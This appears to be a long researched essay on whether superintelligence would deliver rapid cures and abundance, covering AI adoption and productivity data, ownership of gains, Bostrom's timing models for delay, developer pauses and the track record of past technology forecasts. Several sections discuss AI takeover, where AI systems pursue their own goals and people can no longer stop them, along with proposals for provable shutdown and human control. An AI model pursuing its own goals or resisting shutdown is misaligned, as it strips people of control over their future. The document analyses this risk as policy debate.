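A Gallup poll found that in August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In organisations that had adopted AI, 65% of employees said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in collaboration or mental effort.

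Surveys disagree about how many businesses use AI, partly because they ask different questions. The US Census Bureau asks companies whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about use in producing goods or services, but it now asks about use in any part of the business (Federal Reserve, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025. Those firms employed 32% of workers, because large companies use AI more.

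*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI had risen to about a quarter by December 2026. Among companies with 250 or more employees, it was already about 41% in October, as Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The Census Bureau's question now uses the government's term "Super Intelligence", which may confuse some respondents. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for AI in September, but it appears to draw on customers of the payments company Ramp, who may be keener on new software than most.

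AI adoption has not yet raised profits much. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at companies of all sizes in May and June 2026. About 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had affected their organisation's operating profit at all, about the same share as in 2025. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) classed about 6% as high performers, which credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its effect as significant. These companies had redesigned their work around AI, while most of the others had added it to existing routines.

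*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found similar results. Nine in ten said AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year. Those who used AI regularly may not have been able to judge its effects well, since executives' use averaged only an hour and a half a week.

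Official productivity figures are somewhat more encouraging. Output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the rise over the year at 2.4%. Quarterly figures are erratic, and the bureau first estimated this quarter's growth at 3.6%. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous twelve years and 2.2% since 1947. AI may have helped end a slow period, but growth has only returned to about its long-run average.

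This evidence doesn't rule out faster growth later, because most of these companies were using AI that needed frequent supervision, and many had used it for only a year or two. But the evidence does count against forecasts that very capable software will quickly produce very fast growth, because AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2026 while profits and productivity changed much less.

### Who would own the gains?

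Explosive growth would make it much easier to end poverty, but it would not determine who gets the extra income. The world is already rich enough to end extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as living on less than $3 a day, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. About 800 million people are below that line. Even if they had no income at all, raising them all to $3 a day would cost about $880 billion a year, or roughly half of 1% of world output.

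Countries have escaped poverty mainly through economic growth. Around 800 million people in China have left extreme poverty since about 1980, largely because farms and factories became more productive and workers earned more. Growth reached poor people through their wages, and AI could break that link.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the share of income that goes to the owners of capital rises to 100% if machines do everything, but eventually falls to zero if some essential tasks always need people. In the second case, the machines' products become so cheap that nearly all spending goes on human work. Explosive growth therefore occurs in the case where wages make up the smallest share of income. Even if some tasks always need people, workers benefit only if they can do those tasks, and the model assumes that they all can.

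The present trend favours owners over workers. American workers received 52.7% of business output as pay in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics. The share has been falling since about 2000, so AI cannot be the main cause. AI's effect on jobs is still small and mixed. Lichtenberg reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts that companies blamed on AI and 319,000 new jobs building data centres.

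AI's benefits at work also go mostly to people who are already doing well. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults, found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of the hours AI saved. Better-educated, better-paid and more senior workers saved the most time. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jeffrey Jones, 2026) likewise found that AI users were more likely to have good jobs to begin with. But saving time doesn't necessarily raise anyone's pay, and a worker who saves eight hours a week may just be given more work.

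Guyana shows how ownership can matter in an explosively growing economy. Under its 2016 contract with an oil consortium led by ExxonMobil, the companies could keep up to 75% of each year's oil to recover their costs. They split the rest equally with the government, which also received a 2% royalty, so the government at first got about 14.5% of the oil. That was still enough to transform its budget, and its share should grow as the companies recover their costs, but Guyana's output rose much faster than most families' incomes.

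Governments could tax the gains from AI and share the revenue. If world output rose tenfold, a 5% tax shared equally among everyone alive would give each person about $29 a day, nearly ten times the poverty line. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a possible future with enough material abundance to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. It also warns that whoever controls superintelligence might seize power, in which case nobody could make them share the gains.

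The hardest part of ending poverty would be moving money between countries. AI companies and their data centres are mostly in a few rich countries and China, while most people in extreme poverty live in Africa and South Asia. Rich donor countries gave about 0.33% of their national income as official aid in 2024. Poor countries have usually caught up by selling goods and services made with cheap labour, and that strategy would fail if robots and software became cheaper than their workers.

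### A cheap cure that many children don't get

Even a benefit that costs almost nothing may not reach poor families. Diarrhoea still kills more than 400,000 children under five each year, mostly through dehydration. Doctors have had a cure for the dehydration since the late 1960s, a mixture of sugar and salts dissolved in clean water. A packet costs well under a dollar and parents can give it at home, but fewer than half of the world's children with diarrhoea receive it.

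In *What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea?* (2024), Zachary Wagner and colleagues investigated why many children with diarrhea don't get oral rehydration salts. They sent actors posing as parents of a sick child to more than 2,000 private health providers in two Indian states. Most such providers know that the salts are the right treatment, but many give something else, often antibiotics. Providers were 27 percentage points more likely to give the salts when the actor said they wanted them.

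Wagner and colleagues estimated that 42% of the failures arose because providers wrongly believed that parents did not want the salts. Running out of stock explained only 6%, and the chance to earn more from other medicines explained 5%. Faster growth would do little to correct that belief, because the packets are already cheap. An AI adviser could help more by telling parents to ask for the salts by name, if the family has a phone and trusts the advice.

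## Do these benefits require superintelligence, and soon?

People who forecast rapid cures and abundance usually assume that these require superintelligence, and that more people will die if it is delayed. Critics of the race to build it reply that less powerful AI could provide most of the benefits, and that a slower path would be safer.

### The case for specialised tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should stop companies from building AGI and superintelligence but let them build "Tool AI". He thinks the danger comes from combining three properties: high capability, generality and the ability to act alone. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was extremely capable but could only play Go. A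 bot that bids in auctions acts alone but can only bid. Aguirre would allow systems with two of these properties, under careful control, and forbid those with all three.

In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he claims that such tools could provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". He argues that the world already has millions of talented scientists, so AI only needs to give them better instruments. Engineers could also combine narrow tools into larger systems whose steps people can follow. If a system acts on its own, its developers would have to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that number.

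Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof could establish some properties of a program, such as whether a person can always shut it down. He credits this idea partly to Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the institute. AI's success with proofs in 2026 makes the idea more practical, but somebody must still define "always" and "shut down" correctly before a computer can check a proof.

Tegmark argued in 2024 that tools under human control could do almost everything people now want from AI. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the institute organised, likewise says in its preamble that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The statement doesn't explain how tools would bring the benefits, so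 the case for tools depends on Aguirre's arguments and on what tools have already done.

Specialised AI has a good record. AlphaFold only predicts protein structures. The networks that control plasma in tokamaks and the algorithm that picks targets for Moderna's cancer vaccine are just as specialised.

### The case for general systems

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines AI as a virtual biologist that designs and runs experiments and invents new methods, as well as analysing data. He expects the large gains to come from speeding up all of research. He calls the result "a country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase he was still using in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei*.

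Narrow tools need a well-defined task and usually a lot of data, which researchers lack for the causes of diseases such as Alzheimer's. A narrow tool also can't connect a discovery in one field to a problem it solves in another, as biologists eventually did with CRISPR. In mathematics, general-purpose models produced the most famous results of 2026. But people guided much of that work, so the results are better evidence that general models are useful than that we need models that work independently.

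Hebenstreit and colleagues imagined a three-year research project, with 24 months of thinking and 12 of experiments, that allows a rough comparison between narrow tools and a general system. Suppose narrow tools could do three quarters of the thinking 100 times as fast as people, who would still do the rest, while a general system could do all of it 100 times as fast.

| Experiments | Narrow tools | General system |
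|---|---|---|
| At today's speed | 18 months (2 times as fast) | 12 months (3 times) |
| Sped up by robots, as in the most optimistic estimate | 9.6 months (3.8 times) | 3.6 months (10 times) |

While experiments stay slow, tools provide three quarters of the time saving. The general system's advantage over tools grows once robots speed up the experiments, because human thinking then becomes the main delay.

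The same reasoning applies to human supervision. If a person spends a day checking each of 100 decisions, the project takes 100 days longer. That could be most of the total time for a software project, but it adds only about 2% to a 13-year drug programme. Medicine and fusion, where people most want results, are therefore among the fields that keeping people in charge would slow the least.

Aguirre's argument has become harder to apply since he made it. He thought tools would probably be manageable if they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, but the models of late 2026 are far more capable and can work alone for much longer. A government that adopted his rule would have to decide whether to restrict systems that people already use.

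He also concedes that curing all diseases would take longer without superintelligence, and calls this "a real cost". But he adds that if people wait until they can build it safely, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". That is true if the wait is short. At the present rate, though, more than a billion people would die in 20 years.

### "Astronomical Waste"

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what delay would lose on a much larger scale. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and the local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ of them. If each star could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. Assuming a new population of that size every century, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

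Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes at most about 1% of the time available, while extinction would waste all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

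This conclusion requires giving people who may never exist the same weight as people alive today. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad because it harms people who exist or who will exist anyway. On that view, speed matters much more, because people alive today could die of old age before the benefits arrive.

### A year's delay for people now alive

About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of those alive. Suppose that a superintelligence would end all deaths at once if it worked, and kill everyone if it failed. If it were built a year later, about 0.75% of existing people would die during the wait. The delay would therefore save more of them only if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A 10% risk, for example, would have to fall below about 9.3%.

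The exact threshold is lower, because some of those who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the risk after the delay is q, the threshold is 0.75 × (1 − q) points, or about 0.38 points when q is 50%.

The threshold falls much further if the benefits are smaller. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence added G years to each life, a year's delay would cost 60 million people G years each, while a catastrophe would cost everyone 40 + G years. The threshold in percentage points is then

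0.75 × G / (40 + G)

| What superintelligence adds to each life | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.75 points |
| 20 years | 0.25 points |
| 10 years | 0.15 points |
| 3 years, about what eliminating cancer would add | 0.05 points |

Delaying superintelligence would forgo only the benefits that other technology would not provide. If narrower AI would prevent half of the deaths anyway, the threshold in the first row halves. People who expect specialised tools to deliver many of these benefits should therefore be more willing to wait for superintelligence.

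Even if cures always came ten years after superintelligence, building it a year later would still delay them by a year. The threshold would therefore stay near 0.75 points, unless people valued later years less than earlier ones. At a discount of 3% a year, it would fall to about 0.55. But the threshold can fall to zero if something other than AI determines when the cures arrive. For example, if regulators and hospitals could not deliver them before 2045, it would not matter to patients whether superintelligence arrived in 2030 or 2031.

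Counting future generations lowers the threshold again. If 100 billion future people matter as much as those now alive, it falls from 0.75 percentage points to about 0.06, and with the populations in "Astronomical Waste" it is close to zero. However, this leaves out other threats to humanity. Suppose that engineered pandemics and nuclear war together carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and that superintelligence would remove it. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would then have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 points, even if only humanity's survival matters. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighed these two kinds of risk and found that accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

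### Bostrom's 2026 paper

Two decades later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returned to the subject of people now alive. He rejected the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and instead compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient could also die by waiting, and 170,000 people die every day while humanity waits.

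His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

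(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The limits are high because never building superintelligence is such a bad alternative. They don't show that anyone should accept a 97% risk when a few years' work might reduce it.

Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait. The answer depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be today and how quickly safety research reduces the danger. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

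| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The waits are longest when safety research is slow but still useful. If it makes almost no progress, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

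However, the model exaggerates the harm from a short delay. In the model, everyone has the same constant risk of death, so for people to have an average of 40 years left, 2.5% of them must die each year. That is about 200 million deaths, more than three times the real number. The real number is lower because most people alive are young, and most of their deaths are decades away.

This makes a large difference to some of the results. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

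(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105. With m₀ at 2.5%, people should launch when the risk reaches about 19%, which takes eight months from a starting point of 20%. With m₀ at the real 0.75%, they should wait until it reaches 6%, which takes about 11 years. The death rate will rise as today's population ages, but even at 1% the wait would be almost nine years.

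Bostrom tests several other assumptions. When the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting the future by 3% a year changes the best wait from none to 29 years. Expecting a much better life after superintelligence favours launching sooner, as does giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose. A treatment for ageing that came without superintelligence would favour waiting. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would lose fewer lives than waiting ten years would today.

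He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a finished system instead of guessing how it will behave. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they can build AGI, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could backfire. For example, it could become permanent, drive the work into secret military programmes, or let faster chips pile up so that progress is more sudden when the pause ends.

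Critics on the forum objected mainly to the moral starting point. One wrote that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Another pointed out that counting only people's own years of life leaves out their wish for their children to be happy and the world to go on. A third replied that most people do care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. Bostrom answered that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct by itself, but that it could be part of a more plausible view.

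He also writes that the paper doesn't by itself support any policy. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, nevertheless introduced the paper with the words "so we should go for it", but added that a pause might make sense near the end.

### Why developers are slowing down but not stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei says the chance of an AI disaster isn't fixed, and he thinks careful training, testing and regulation can make it very small. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. But he does want AI development to go more slowly, and proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how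 fast AI may improve itself and how fast the most advanced models progress.

Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company needed the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

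About seven million people die in six weeks. If superintelligence would end all deaths and the delay postponed it by the full six weeks, the delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.09 percentage points to make up for those deaths. The actual postponement would probably be shorter, because another company could still build superintelligence first, and the required cut in risk would shrink in proportion.

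*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) explains why the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, disagrees with Amodei. The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes Amodei for asserting, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

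Paul Christiano gave a more alarming estimate the same month. He heads the Alignment Research Center, helped to invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in Toronto, he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview a week later, he put the risk over the next year alone nearer to 10% than 1%, and said it would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

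By a takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He thinks many people would be reasonably likely to die, but not necessarily everyone. If half of all takeovers would kill everyone, a 10% risk of takeover means a 5% risk of everyone dying, and a year's pause would have to cut that 5% risk by about 15% to reach the 0.75-point threshold. If the risk of everyone dying were only 1%, the pause would have to cut it by three quarters. In either case, only postponing the danger would not be enough. The calculation also leaves out the loss of human self-determination, which Christiano considers terrible even if people survive.

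An OpenAI board member wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that fixing the problem would take months, perhaps up to a year. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI, and admitted that few people share his view.

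Christiano's argument exposes a weakness in Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. If a rival could steal the finished system or the methods behind it, the leading company could not safely pause when Bostrom thinks a pause would help most. Spending a few months on security now could make that pause possible. Amodei gave better security as one reason for Anthropic's delay, but the delay's six-week minimum is shorter than Christiano thinks the work would take.

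## How have earlier promises and forecasts of this kind turned out?

Politicians and scientists promised cheap energy, longer lives and the end of disease long before anyone expected AI to deliver them. Some of those promises failed and others came true decades late. In a few cases, though, progress was much faster than most experts expected.

### Promises that failed or came late

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same speech he predicted fast and safe travel, an end to great famines, and much longer lives as scientists learned what causes ageing.

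Supporters of nuclear power have often claimed that Strauss meant fusion, which was then a secret programme. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about power from fission reactors, and he said that electricity too cheap to meter might be "close at hand". A year later he called fusion a very long-range prospect.

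Fission became a major source of electricity, but customers still pay for each unit they use. The president of a Cleveland power company had called the idea of unmetered electricity "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Strauss's other predictions were more accurate. Flying is far safer than it was in 1954, famines kill many fewer people, and American life expectancy has risen from about 70 to 79.

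Fusion power has repeatedly failed to arrive when predicted. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who led India's atomic energy commission, predicted it within about two decades. When a reporter at the next conference asked how long it would take, he answered "Twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems. A February 1968 report, reprinted in Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, included the promise "Power within 30 years". In 1971 the physicist Richard Post published "An Optimist's Fusion Power Timetable", which had fusion plants supplying the grid by 1990, according to OODA Loop.

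*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) collects 45 forecasts published between 1986 and 2022 and fits a curve to them. Adding the number of years in each forecast to the year it was made gives the date when researchers expected fusion energy.

| Year of forecast | Expected wait for the first fusion electricity | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 |
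| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 |

The predicted date for fusion power slipped by almost 30 years in two decades, then stayed the same for ten years. That stability is a hopeful sign, but a weak one, because individual predictions vary widely around the trend. Takeda and colleagues also counted writers who were only repeating the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away.

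Defenders of fusion reply that the early dates depended on funding that never came. In 1976, American government planners gave dates ranging from about 1990 with the largest budget they considered to never with the smallest. Actual spending later fell below the smallest. Nobody can know whether a larger budget would have been enough. A veteran plasma physicist adds in Physics Today that people used to make the same joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft. Missed dates are a reason to distrust the next date, but they don't show that a technology is impossible.

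In June 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome and said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". The following year Francis Collins, who led the public genome project, and the geneticist Victor McKusick predicted that gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness would be on sale by 2020.

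Most common diseases involve hundreds or thousands of genetic differences, each with a tiny effect, so a patient's genome seldom pointed to a treatment. The benefits came mainly in some cancers and rare diseases. In 2023, for example, American regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. Researchers had found the treatment's target 15 years earlier by comparing many people's genomes. Meanwhile, the cost of reading a genome fell from about $100 million to under $1,000.

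Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, then added "It might be 10 years", according to The New Republic.

Ten years later, radiologists are still in demand. They earned an average of $571,000 in the US in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% after 2016. US government statisticians expect radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

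The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's forecast from his advice. The forecast was partly right, because AI now matches specialists at finding some abnormalities. But the advice would have been right only if reading scans were nearly the whole job, hospitals accepted reports that no doctor had signed, and cheaper scans left demand unchanged. Hinton has since said that he thought too narrowly about image analysis and got the timing wrong, though not the direction, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. AI could still replace many radiologists, but a hospital that had followed his advice would now be short of them.

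### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

Forecasters badly underestimated solar power. In 2009 the International Energy Agency expected the world to have 244 gigawatts of solar panels by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, and in 2024 alone it added more than twice as much. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford compared nearly 3,000 forecasts of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average forecast was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Over a decade, costs fall by 80% at that rate, compared with 23% at the average forecast rate.

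Many experts were also too pessimistic about COVID-19 vaccines. The fastest vaccine developed until then, for mumps, had taken about four years. When the American official Anthony Fauci suggested 12 to 18 months, Paul Offit, who helped invent a rotavirus vaccine, called it "ridiculously optimistic". Pfizer and BioNTech developed theirs in 11 months.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised even people with excellent forecasting records. In 2022, the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

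A few weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median answers were a 10% chance by 2027 and 60% by 2040. Some doubters argued that such problems needed new concepts, not just known techniques. One expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the survey and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis two months after that.

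### What the successes had in common

In each of the fast cases, people could produce the thing cheaply and repeatedly, learned quickly whether each attempt had worked, and could mostly use existing institutions.

| Promise | Cheap to repeat? | How soon people learn from an attempt | New institutions or rules needed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap solar panels | Yes | Days | Few | Faster than expected |
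| COVID-19 vaccines | Yes | Months, because the virus was spreading | Few, but much public money | Faster than expected |
| AI proofs | Yes | Up to a month | None | Faster than expected |
| Reading genomes | Yes | Days | None | Very fast |
| Treatments based on genomes | No | Years | Some | Late |
| Replacing radiologists | Yes | Quickly on old scans, slowly for patients' health | Yes, on liability and payment | Not by the stated date |
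| Fission power too cheap to meter | No | Years | Yes, on safety and waste | Failed |
| Fusion power | No | Years | Some | Late |

The two genome rows are the most useful comparison because both come from the same scientific project. Sequencing machines improved as fast as engineers could test them, while each new treatment had to wait for tests in patients.

This pattern comes from only eight cases, and patterns are easy to find once the results are known. The Apollo programme is an exception to it. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy promised a Moon landing within the decade, and astronauts landed in 1969 using huge, expensive rockets. But the programme only had to succeed a few times, at almost any price, and it did not make the trip affordable. Twelve people have walked on the Moon, none since 1972.

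FRI's 2022 tournament is a better test because the participants made their forecasts in advance. The same groups that underestimated AI were too hopeful about green technology that relies on heavy equipment. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines removed about 10,000.

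### What forecasters expect now

Since 2016 the forecasting site Metaculus has let anyone predict when the first fusion power station of at least 100 megawatts will start operating. In July 2025 the median answer from 251 people was November 2041. They gave a one-in-four chance to a date before May 2034 and the same chance to a date after September 2055. The median is close to the 2041 implied by the fusion researchers' own statements, though the forecasters may well have read those statements.

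Metaculus forecasters expect a long wait before fusion supplies much of the world's energy. In August 2025, their estimate for *When will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's primary energy?* (2022) was 2075. *By five years after AGI, will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's energy?* (2024) is closer to the claims about superintelligence, and in January 2025 its 35 forecasters put the chance at 12%.

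In medicine, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2025 panel expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 5% of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters expected 45% in 2040. In FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from June and July 2026, the median expert expected life expectancy in the United States to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Statisticians calculate life expectancy from one year's death rates, so it would jump as soon as a treatment for ageing cut deaths among the old. The median expert evidently doesn't expect a treatment that doubles the lifespan this century.

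Economists expect growth to rise only a little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 leading economists surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 gave a median forecast of 2.5% a year for the United States. They saw a 14% chance of very rapid progress by 2030, meaning that AI could run companies as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial work. Even in that case, they expected growth of about 3.5%, with an 80% chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1% and 7%. They cited slow adoption, ageing populations, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres as limits on growth.

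That is far below the explosive growth that some models predict when machines can do nearly all work. The models may leave out real obstacles, or the economists may be relying too much on history, which has no example of such machines. FRI's 2026 panel forecast somewhat faster growth. The median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. For developing economies, the median was close to 6%, not much above recent growth. Some panellists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

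These forecasts have several weaknesses:

- All of them predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which might have changed some forecasters' minds about AI.
- In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a program that simply extended the current trend. People who did well on short-term questions also held no particular view about long-term risks, so a good record is little guide to 2050.
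- Questions can be hard to settle. Mati_Roy (2020), in *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?*, asked Metaculus users for a date, and the site closed the question as "Ambiguous" days after the National Ignition Facility announced ignition in December 2022.
- Surveys contain mistakes. After readers found an error in how Forecasting Research Institute had presented one question in its first results, it revised the report.

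Forecasters do better over short periods. Epoch AI compared forecasts for 2025 with the results on several AI tests. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. But the forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low.

### Who gains from a forecast?

People who predict large benefits often profit when others believe them. Helion raised $1.5 billion partly by promising to produce net electricity from its Polaris prototype in 2024 and to supply Microsoft with power by 2028, as Neuhauser (2026) reports in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*.

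Helion has since weakened both promises. The company now says on its website that the plant will "begin initial operations" in 2028, but does not define that phrase. An executive said this summer that the plant would not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. Helion has also changed its goal for Polaris from net electricity to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy become electricity. It says the term "net electricity" had caused confusion.

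Investors did not seem discouraged. Helion's valuation rose from $5.4 billion in January 2025 to $15.5 billion in June 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*). In October the US government planned to invest another $175 million (Stenlund, 2026, *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*, "The US invests billions in Sam Altman's fusion company"; the billions are Swedish kronor).

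Sam Altman stands to gain from two of the benefits he predicts. He testified in May 2026 that he owned about a third of the fusion company Helion, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025, according to GeekWire. If he has kept all his shares, they would be worth more than $4 billion at Helion's June valuation. Oninvest also lists a $258 million stake in Retro Biosciences, which hopes to add ten healthy years to human life.

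OpenAI also agreed in 2024 to secure future energy from Helion. Altman said he had recused himself from that deal "on both sides", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). But he also testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it as a good deal.

Sceptics have interests too. The power companies that mocked "too cheap to meter" made their money from metered electricity. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a survey about AI overtaking superforecasters (*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). In the online discussion *Current State of Nuclear Fusion Power*, a former MIT researcher recalls that his colleagues doubted laser fusion in the 1980s. He thought their doubts came partly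 from real analysis and partly from rivalry for research money, since they worked on tokamaks.

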